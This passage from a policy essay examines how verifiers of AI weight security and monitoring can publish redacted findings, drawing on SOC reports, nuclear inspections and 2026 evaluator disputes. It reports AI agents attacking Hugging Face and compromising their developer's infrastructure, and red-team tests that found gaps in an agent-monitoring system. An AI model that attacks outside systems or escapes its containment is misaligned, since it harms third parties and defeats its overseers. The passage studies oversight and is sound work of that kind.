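> **Finding 3: outbound limit.** Larkfield's Framework, version 2.1, requires that ten skilled hackers with $1 million and six months be unable to remove a full copy of the weights, even if they hack or bribe one employee. On 24 April, the verifier found that this requirement was not met and rated the severity critical, the highest of four grades. Each control worked as designed, but together they left enough time to copy the weights before staff would have noticed. Larkfield changed the controls, and the verifier tested the change on 12 May and found the requirement met for all routes examined. The verifier has removed from this report the route and its timings (they would help attackers), the size of the model (a trade secret), employees' names (personal data) and one sentence based on confidential government information. These removals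 do not change the result or the severity.

Larkfield's communications staff might prefer this:

> **Finding 3: outbound limit.** The verifier tested the outbound limit on all 40 servers and found that every server stayed within it. Staff reviewed outbound traffic every day of the period. The verifier made one recommendation to strengthen the controls, and Larkfield has acted on it.

Every sentence in the last version is true, but a reader would conclude that Larkfield had passed and then improved on a good result. The text doesn't quote the requirement, so the reader can't tell whether Larkfield met it, and it doesn't mention that anything is missing.

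The two redactions differ in how many possible events their wording fits. The bad version would read the same if the verifier had suggested a minor improvement to sound measures. It doesn't mention a retest, so it would also fit if Larkfield had changed the cap and the repair hadn't worked. The good version can only mean that the measures failed, Larkfield repaired them and the verifier confirmed the repair. Larkfield had evidently been relying on measures that didn't meet its own promise, so readers of the good version might treat its next unverified claim with more caution. They can also see that the repair took no more than 18 days, which is to Larkfield's credit.

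The bad version is also worse for security. It reveals the number of servers and suggests that each has its own limit, while the good version mentions neither. Someone who concentrates on removing embarrassing facts can easily neglect to remove dangerous ones.

Larkfield might instead ask for a black bar over the result. Experienced readers would probably guess that it hid a failure, since a developer has no reason to hide a pass. But they couldn't be sure, and less experienced readers might assume it covered a technical detail.

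### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

Accountants already write security reports in a restricted form, the SOC 2 report, and a public form, the SOC 3 report. SOC 2 was one of the certifications Anthropic held when it activated ASL-3. The audit firm Schellman says SOC 2 reports are only for readers who know enough about the service and its limits, such as management, customers and customers' auditors, and that these readers may be bound by a confidentiality agreement. A company can give a SOC 3 report to anyone.

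An accounting firm must take the steps of a SOC 2 examination before it can produce a public SOC 3 report, according to Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*. PBMares' *SOC 3 Reports* explains that the public report keeps the auditor's opinion and management's assertion but leaves out the detailed tables of tests. The *Illustrative SOC 3 Report* (2023) from the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants, also includes the system's boundaries and the company's main commitments to its customers. Containment reports could follow this arrangement, with one investigation producing two documents that both include the auditor's opinion.

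The missing tables are a problem, however, because they show SOC 2 readers which tests a control failed. An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite some failures if other controls make up for them, so someone with only the SOC 3 report may never learn of the failures. By the standard of the table above, the public version of a containment report would have to include at least the number and severity of failures.

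The opinion also concerns compliance with general criteria, and like any compliance check, it doesn't establish whether the attackers named in Larkfield's requirement would succeed. ANS (2025), a British provider of managed computer services, describes its controls as giving "reasonable assurance" that it achieved its service commitments and system requirements, judged by criteria for matters such as security and availability. A bank that wants more detail than the SOC 3 report gives can ask for the SOC 2 report and threaten to choose another supplier, but people living near a possible bioweapon attack can't do either.

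### Security inspections at nuclear plants

Nuclear security is closer to containment, because the inspectors test defences against a defined attacker and most of the people at risk are not customers. The NRC's *Plant Inspection Findings* explains that, under a rule the agency's commissioners set in 2004, the NRC publishes the cover letters of its security inspection reports but withholds the details of the findings to avoid informing a possible adversary. The commissioners also gave guidance on what the NRC may tell the public in a cover letter, and in 2006 the NRC added a model letter to its instructions for inspectors.

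Each year the NRC also sends Congress the results in two parts, one public and one not, and cites the regulation that allows it to withhold the second. The public part for 2025, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, counts 162 inspections and 64 findings. All but two of the findings were in the lowest category of significance. It also gives the results of 33 exercises in which a mock force attacked a site:

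| Result | Exercises in 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The site carried out its defence plan as the rules require |
| Marginal | 1 | The defenders saved the site, but the attackers first reached some of their targets |
| Indeterminate | 0 | Something went wrong with the exercise, so there is no result |
| Ineffective | 2 | The site did not show that it could carry out its defence plan effectively |

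Outsiders can learn a good deal from this without learning how to attack a plant. They can see that the defence was ineffective in about one exercise in sixteen. Cybersecurity accounts for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants, which shows where the plants are weakest without naming any of them. The NRC also publicly defines its grades, so readers know what "marginal" means.

The report also shows why counts of findings should come with a description of how thorough the inspections were. The number of findings fell by 48% in a year, although the number of inspections fell by only 10%. The NRC attributes the fall to real reductions in several areas, but also to a change in how it inspects. From June 2025, its inspectors checked only the minimum number of items unless a plant did badly. A reader can't tell how much of the fall reflects better security.

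The second warning concerns severity grades. Sites had eight ineffective exercises between 2018 and 2025, and the NRC gave every resulting finding its lowest grade, Green, which means "very low" security significance. There may be good reasons for this, but the public report doesn't include them, and to an outsider it looks odd to grade a failed defence of a nuclear site this low. A containment report that grades a problem as minor should give the reason in a sentence, even if it can't describe the problem.

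Parts of the nuclear arrangement don't transfer to AI. The NRC oversees dozens of plants, so it can report ineffective exercises without revealing which plants had them, but a report on Larkfield alone can't offer that anonymity. All the power plants have to defend against the same defined threat, so their results are comparable, whereas each AI developer chooses its own requirement. The NRC can also order a plant to shut down, while a private verifier can only publish, so the public version of its report matters much more than a nuclear inspector's.

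After the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC plans to stop running mock attacks on nuclear plants and instead observe a single exercise that the plant's operator conducts. An AI developer could cite this as a precedent for testing its own containment while a verifier watches. The precedent would be weak, because the NRC has run these exercises for several inspection cycles and knows how to recognize a hard one.

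### Does redaction only move the trust?

One objection to a redacted report is that it changes little, because instead of trusting Larkfield, outsiders have to trust a verifier that Larkfield chose and whose evidence they can't examine. Government reviews face the same complaint. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, criticised a White House plan to review AI models behind closed doors, asking how the public would know that approved models had no major problems.

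The objection is right that some trust remains, but the amount matters, and a rough calculation shows how much it can vary. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Larkfield's measures are sufficient. Larkfield would say they are either way, so its statement leaves the reader at 50%. Suppose also that a verifier always passes sufficient measures and has a 70% chance of finding the gap in insufficient ones, as in the earlier example of shopping for verifiers. A pass then raises the reader's estimate to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. If the verifier keeps quiet about half the gaps they find, a pass raises it only to about 61%. If two honest verifiers work independently and both report a pass, it rises to about 92%.

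The full report is useful even to people who will never read it, because other auditors can use it to check the verifier's work. Brundage and colleagues want other auditors with access to the unredacted report to be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that exact repetition may be impossible where the original test relied on a company's secret techniques, but a second team could still recheck the arithmetic on Larkfield's outbound limit. A verifier who knows that a regulator or a competitor may one day read the full report has a strong reason to make the public version match it.

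The verifier can make later checks more reliable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day of release. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can recover the text from it, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. A court or regulator that obtained the report three years later could confirm that no one had rewritten it.

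Others can also examine a verifier's work in public without exposing the systems it inspected. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), the agency's internal watchdog, audited the programme that inspects cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It found unclear guidance, poorly defined expectations for maintaining inspectors' training qualifications, redundant tasks and staff who didn't always report their hours accurately, and it made nine recommendations. An attacker couldn't learn how to get into a plant from these public findings.

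Accountants have some of this structure too. The AICPA writes the professional standards for SOC work, and its *System and Organization Controls* page warns firms about the ethical risks of business arrangements with companies that sell SOC 2 software. Containment verifiers have no comparable body yet. Until they do, the objection is strongest when only Larkfield and its verifier have seen the full report.

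## Disputes over publication in 2026

OpenAI has a 61-page report by outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research on its system for monitoring its own AI agents, but the public has only a broad summary. The terms of the researchers' work are part of a wider argument in 2026 over what outsiders may publish after working inside an AI company. That argument has mostly concerned containment in its second sense, keeping agents within their limits. But a verifier who checks whether criminals could steal a model's weights would negotiate with the same companies, probably over similar contracts.

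### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

The pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA. These precautions made it hard to take files out, so the published text became the obvious place where confidential information might leak.

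The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood did not verify the fixes.

OpenAI gave the evaluators generous access but was much stricter about publication. The two organisations agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, the evaluators had been free to tell readers about redactions. This time they could not do so independently, though they disclosed this restriction and said they expected more transparency in future.

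METR published its post, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Readers can conclude from it that two outsiders who could see the code found problems worth fixing in only three weeks. To its credit, OpenAI let that unflattering fact appear.

Readers can't conclude that the monitoring now works. They have only OpenAI's statement that it made the fixes, and that statement doesn't cover any vulnerabilities outside its production safeguards. The researchers also assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July, at least three months before the post appeared. OpenAI was already expanding the system then, and the expansion may have closed other gaps or opened new ones.

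The effect of any redactions is even harder to judge. If evaluators can't independently disclose redactions, even readers who know about this restriction can't tell whether a summary that mentions none is complete or whether OpenAI removed the most serious finding. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic, which METR (2026) described in March. David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He too found new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had patched. METR added that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker learns nothing from that statement, but a reader can open Anthropic's report and see which claims held up. CNA's account of the OpenAI pilot doesn't give readers a similar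 set of claims against which to judge the findings.

OpenAI's terms would be unremarkable for a private security test, since companies often pay people to attack their systems and publish nothing. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, the evaluators said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. The problem is counting a private test as outside scrutiny, and OpenAI told CNBC that the work was part of its approach to independent testing. For the test to count as outside scrutiny, the public would need at least a note from the evaluators on whether anything important was missing.

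### The report on the Hugging Face attack

While the pilot was still running, OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Two were from METR, and the third was from Redwood and worked under contract to METR. They published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

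OpenAI chose the period the team could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven questions. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's plans for preventing a repeat, or OpenAI's own report on the attack, which the team did not see before publication.

OpenAI gave the researchers more access as the work went on. It had planned a single two-day visit. In their first draft, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two more days. In their second draft, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them a third time and gave them a fuller set. Verifiers can evidently get more access by writing a draft that lists its own gaps, at least when the developer wants the final report to be credible.

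By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people couldn't read all that in six days, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

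OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. But the report opens with a "redaction summary statement" in which the evaluators say that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The evaluators had tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to describe each redaction, and the statement was their way to tell readers if they had failed to agree on something important.

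Many of the smaller removals are visible in the text. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited direct quotations to 30, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased some of the rest in curly brackets. Footnotes mark where OpenAI removed figures about the transcripts and part of one agent's name.

The statement can't make up for the narrow scope, because OpenAI had no need to redact answers to questions that nobody investigated. It also doesn't cover what the evaluators softened themselves. After feedback from OpenAI, they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They explain in a footnote that METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing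 and redacting the report.

Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, and few evaluators are this open about the pressure on them. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has an understandable reason not to offend the company. Still, readers should rely more on the report's factual findings than on its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

### METR's other statements on removed text

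After METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed in an online discussion what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said the omissions had not affected the conclusions or the tone. He also thought review by the company was reasonable for a document that wasn't meant as robust formal oversight. His list reveals nothing confidential, and readers can use it to judge whether such material might have mattered.

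Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the four companies. METR stated at the top that, except where noted, no company's redactions had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Because this single statement covers all four companies, readers can at least see that METR held them to the same test.

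For its risk reports, by contrast, Anthropic writes the report and METR publishes a separate review. METR received an unredacted version of the *Sabotage Risk Report* along with other material (METR, 2026), so it could base its opinion on the complete argument. Its full review mentions five passages in that version that were missing from the public one.

METR published two versions of this review, one of Anthropic's report of 11 February and one of a revised draft it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the draft, and promised a further review if any changes in the update materially affected its opinions. METR (2026) made the same promise in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks from automating AI research. The promise protects readers against a company getting a favourable review of one text and then publishing another. In October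 and November, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

Larkfield could copy this arrangement for containment. It would write its own public account of its security, and a verifier who had read the unredacted account would publish an opinion on the public one. The verifier would still have to inspect the servers.

### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

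In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person. These sources were anonymous, and a company may eventually accept less control than it seeks during negotiations. However, Reuters had also seen a contract, and reported that existing terms can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

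Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

Treating new firms differently makes some sense. A firm that has never handled a developer's secrets may not recognise one, so a second reader would help. But a right to approve the report goes well beyond checking it for secrets, because Anthropic could withhold approval over a conclusion it disliked. New firms also most need a good relationship with Anthropic, since that is how they would earn the freedom to publish. A narrower rule would let Anthropic check every new firm's report for confidential facts but give it no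 say over the conclusions.

OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Two weeks later, METR and Redwood revealed that they could not independently disclose redactions in the summer pilot. OpenAI had set those terms before its September assurance, so the pilot may have been an exception or followed an older practice. Either way, the assurance did not match the terms of an evaluation that OpenAI was about to release.

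The difference between approving a text and redacting confidential information can also be small. The broad definition of "confidential information" in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpt would let a company remove almost any sentence without claiming a right to approve the text.

### Trade secrets and the case for independence

The companies worry most that embedded evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. This worry is reasonable, because METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who learns a useful technique at one company will still know it when working at the other. Both companies are seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars, so a leak would cost them more.

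Honest evaluators can also lose secrets. On 31 August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a developer deciding how much to show METR would want to know about both incidents.

According to one of Reuters' sources, the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Either measure would protect secrets without giving the company power over the report. However, staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and exclusive contracts would quickly use up the few qualified teams and make each evaluator more dependent on its only client. Separate teams for each developer, with no shared files, would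 probably be a better compromise.

The hardest cases arise when a fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions. The agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face report is an example. OpenAI treats the exact wording of the reasoning as intellectual property, but readers need a version as close to the original as possible to understand why the agents attacked. Paraphrase gives them some of the evidence, but the evaluators were sometimes unsure what the original meant and marked those places.

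Evaluators answer that a report is little use if its subject can change the findings. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the evaluators' open letter, whose demands include independent control of findings. Marc Warner, who runs Accenture's Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic was then still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

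Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, made much the same point as Daniel Kokotajlo about developers' control over access. She said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The footnote in the Hugging Face report supports her, because its writers describe weighing such a cost.

The two cases conflict less over containment than over most other subjects. A developer can have a strong claim to keep its network design secret, but it has no comparable claim to withhold a finding that the measures did not meet the requirement.

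### What OpenAI agreed with its assessors in November

OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November that let its four embedded assessors publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. Apollo Research described its terms in the most detail, and thezvi quotes them. Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods, conclusions, limitations and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them.

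This is a clear improvement for readers over the summer pilot, because Apollo can tell them when OpenAI has removed the evidence for a finding and how much the missing evidence matters.

Apollo accepted a tighter restriction on publishing what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines to confirm them, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

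At Larkfield, this rule against printing unsupported claims would work well for some facts and badly for others. Suppose an engineer tells the verifier that someone left a copy of the weights on an unprotected test machine. The verifier can look for the machine and report what they find. But if the engineer says that the outbound limit was switched off for a week last year, and the logs no longer exist, the verifier needs Larkfield's confirmation. Without it, readers would learn only that Larkfield had refused to confirm something. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken, but the company under examination may be the only one able to support a claim.

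OpenAI also controls some of the evidence before anyone writes a report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally.

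The other assessors' terms differ. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was internal. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining, though OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

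Mother Jones argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors and OpenAI themselves announced the restrictions it criticises. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed similarly said that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

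OpenAI says that public reports by independent assessors can give people a clearer view of how developers manage risks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how evaluators should work, so OpenAI can satisfy it with almost any publication terms.

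In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, citing about 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI now has a new reason to be careful about what assessors publish, because an unfavourable finding might help the state's case. Apollo's ban on removing findings merely because they are unfavourable will therefore matter more than it would have in the summer.

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, broader than the summer pilot, but have not yet settled its scope. If it covers the vulnerabilities from the pilot, METR could check whether OpenAI's fixes work and publish the result without describing the vulnerabilities.

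## What company policies and laws require

Evaluators negotiated the 2026 publication terms contract by contract, and a company can renegotiate such terms with each new evaluator. Company policies and laws apply without negotiation, but they guarantee outsiders little about containment. Anthropic has committed to an outside review of its overall argument about risk, but only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI requires outside audits of its security, but its own staff decide whether the security is sufficient. California's law requires developers to keep the commitments in their Frameworks, even if those commitments are vague.

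### Anthropic's external review

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of the company's models and the protections against them, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff write the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. In an external review, an outside organisation reads a nearly complete version and publishes its opinion.

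Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable when it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five) or by helping to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 81-fold. A model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and kept the overall pace steady.

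The weapons thresholds do not trigger this requirement. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic promises to protect it at least as well as ASL-3 did. But Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on that model without any outside review, as long as the model couldn't also automate research. This is a large gap for containment, because terrorists would have an obvious reason to steal the model's weights.

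A report counts as significantly redacted if the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust makes that judgement. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version omits too much. Anthropic can avoid a compulsory review by publishing more, which is a good incentive on most subjects. The incentive works less well for security, where some redaction is unavoidable, so whether a review is required depends largely on how important the company's leaders think the missing details are.

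The Trust can close part of the gap. Version 3.2, which Anthropic introduced on 29 April 2026, lets the Trust request an external review of a Risk Report or sections of it. The Trust could therefore ask for a review of the security section alone, even for a model below the research threshold. But the review may be private, so the public might learn nothing from it.

### Who reviews, and what they see

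Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Under the policy, the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose incentives favour candour, and gives the example of avoiding teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. This example doesn't rule out a firm that earns a large part of its income from AI developers.

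The skills the policy asks for are less well suited to containment. Reviewers need significant experience with tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI models, including the ways a model might mislead its testers, but the policy doesn't mention experience breaking into computer systems. Someone who meets all its criteria might read that Larkfield, the invented developer, limits each server to one megabyte per second and see nothing wrong.

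Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers by expertise, provided that at least one of them reviews each section. It could sensibly give the security section to security specialists, for example. But one reviewer might then judge how dangerous the model is and another how well Anthropic protects it, while nobody outside the company judges whether the protection is adequate for the danger. Making one reviewer responsible for the whole argument could prevent this, but the policy doesn't require it.

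Anthropic may withhold a passage from reviewers only to comply with a legal prohibition or to preserve its legal rights, such as the right to treat a fact as confidential. It expects to do this rarely, and says that sensitivity or the risk of a leak would not be reason enough. It also expects to spend some time answering their questions.

Anthropic's policy gives reviewers access to a Risk Report, but no right to inspect a server, sample access logs or commission an attack exercise. The report covers the security measures in place and discusses how effective they are, so a reviewer can judge whether Anthropic's reasoning supports its conclusions about theft. The review covers the whole risk argument, including the premise that containment works, and a reviewer may have to take the company's word for that premise.

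The review also comes late for a check on containment, because the report covers models that are already in use. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so an opinion could arrive 37 days after the board received the report. Anthropic hopes that reviews will eventually be finished before the board considers a report, and may make that a rule.

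If a much more capable model appears between two Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of its risks, but only Risk Reports have to be reviewed. The new model could therefore be in use for months before a review of its risks is required.

### What reviewers may publish and Anthropic may redact

The reviewer has to address whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The reviewer also describes the general nature and scope of the redactions, without revealing the redacted text. The review assesses whether the stated reasons for the redactions are convincing, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text bears on any of the reviewer's disagreements.

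The reviewer's assessment of the redactions is probably the most useful part of the policy for people who see only the public version. If the security section is almost empty, the reviewer could tell them whether the missing material mattered. Reviewers must leave confidential information, including a model's architecture, cost and size, out of their published report. They are otherwise free to publish, and may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review. These terms are considerably better than the editorial control that Anthropic reportedly sought from some embedded evaluators in October.

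Anthropic's grounds for redacting a Risk Report are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. They resemble the four grounds for redacting a containment report. Two are broader than their names suggest, since legal duties include contracts with third parties and intellectual property includes "other confidential business information". Claude runs in other companies' data centres, so a confidentiality clause with one of those companies could cover how that company protects the weights. The policy's list is also explicitly incomplete, so Anthropic can redact on other grounds.

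Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a short reason for each. Version 3.4 of its policy introduced this requirement, although Anthropic says its previous Risk Report already disclosed redactions. Readers will at least know when something is missing, which readers of the METR and Redwood summary in October could not.

The same version also limits who is guaranteed the fully unredacted report. All staff with regular clearance used to receive it, but Anthropic now guarantees it only to a group of at least 200, and the rest get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explains that some information may be important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows. That is a good reason to restrict security details, but the change also means that fewer people inside the company can notice when the public version gives a false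 impression.

### What changed from version 2.2

The ASL-3 Security Standard in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to plan outside audits and attack tests to check containment. Version 3.4 does not require such plans, though Anthropic may well continue the audits. For the lower weapons threshold, the company commits to keeping protections at least as robust as those of ASL-3 and to publishing updates in its Risk Reports.

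Version 2.2 also required Anthropic's staff to write an affirmative case that the measures met the standard. If they couldn't, the company had to restrict deployment and further scaling. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the report. A damning external review has no automatic effect, though Anthropic would have to explain itself publicly.

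Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to consult experts but could keep their opinions private. Under version 3.4, an external reviewer publishes a report that Anthropic doesn't write. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the employee who led the rewrite, welcomes the move towards external review and argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thinks that the Risk Reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI's caution seems right for containment, because the newer policy gains outside scrutiny of arguments but loses outside tests of security.

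The annual outside review of procedural compliance remained unchanged. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time, but not that its security would prevent theft.

Most of the ambitious containment standards in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy are recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that automate research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which should withstand most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. For the latter, it also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. A verifier could measure the company against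 them, but falling short would breach its policy only in some situations that depend on what its competitors do.

Under its plans for the research threshold, Anthropic would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It would report on the state of this monitoring in its Risk Reports, subject to external review. The logs, if complete, would give a verifier excellent evidence of whether controls had operated over time, provided the verifier could examine them directly instead of reading a summary.

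### OpenAI's security audits

OpenAI comes closer to requiring outside verification of containment. The April 2025 version of *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* says the company will require a set of security practices for every model with "High" capability, meaning it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. One of these practices is independent auditing, in which third-party auditors must regularly validate the company's security controls for both "compliance with relevant standards" and "robustness against identified threats".

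The second phrase matters most, because an auditor who checked only compliance would pass all five of Larkfield's measures, while one who checked robustness might find the gap between them. OpenAI's wording therefore at least partly covers whether measures are sufficient, unlike the wording of a SOC 2 report.

But OpenAI identifies the threats, and the Framework doesn't state which attackers the security should withstand, what resources they have or how long they might spend. An auditor could agree on a precise threat with OpenAI before starting, as Larkfield's verifier did. The public wouldn't know whether that threat was an amateur hacker or an intelligence service unless the published summary included it.

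OpenAI also says only that the audits happen "regularly", and doesn't require one to be finished before a model reaches the High threshold. A High model must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only models at the higher "Critical" level need them during development. Waiting until deployment makes sense for preventing misuse by customers, who don't have access before then. It makes less sense for preventing theft, because a thief can copy the weights of a finished model while it awaits release.

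OpenAI decides internally whether its safeguards are sufficient. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the controls against each route to severe harm, gives evidence of how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members the company's leaders appoint, judges whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise that risk. The leaders make the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion, and OpenAI may commission outside stress tests, but neither is required.

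This internal process has become more demanding since the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to release. At each stage, staff assess whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, which tests whether those systems contain agents within their environment. The advisory group "may" review the conclusions, but the document describes no formal role for outside verifiers in the decision.

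OpenAI commits to periodically sharing security audit findings, repairs and key figures internally and to publishing a summary of them. Its disclosures about safeguards more generally may leave out material "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". OpenAI's Framework doesn't require it to mark what it has removed or explain why, so its readers have a weaker right than Anthropic's readers to know that something is missing.

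It is also somewhat unclear how binding the audit requirement is. It appears in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, which OpenAI warns against treating as a definitive list. However, OpenAI introduces the practices in the appendix's security section with "We will require". The more natural reading is that OpenAI has committed to independent audits but left itself free to choose their form.

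The Framework gave the least guidance at the level where containment matters most. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September it announced in *OpenAI's Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and the announcement still linked to the page for the April 2025 version. Astra seems to have reached the threshold before OpenAI published the rules for it. The announcement describes stronger safeguards for Astra, but an auditor needs to know the standard before the test, for the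 same reasons as at Larkfield.

### Other developers' Frameworks

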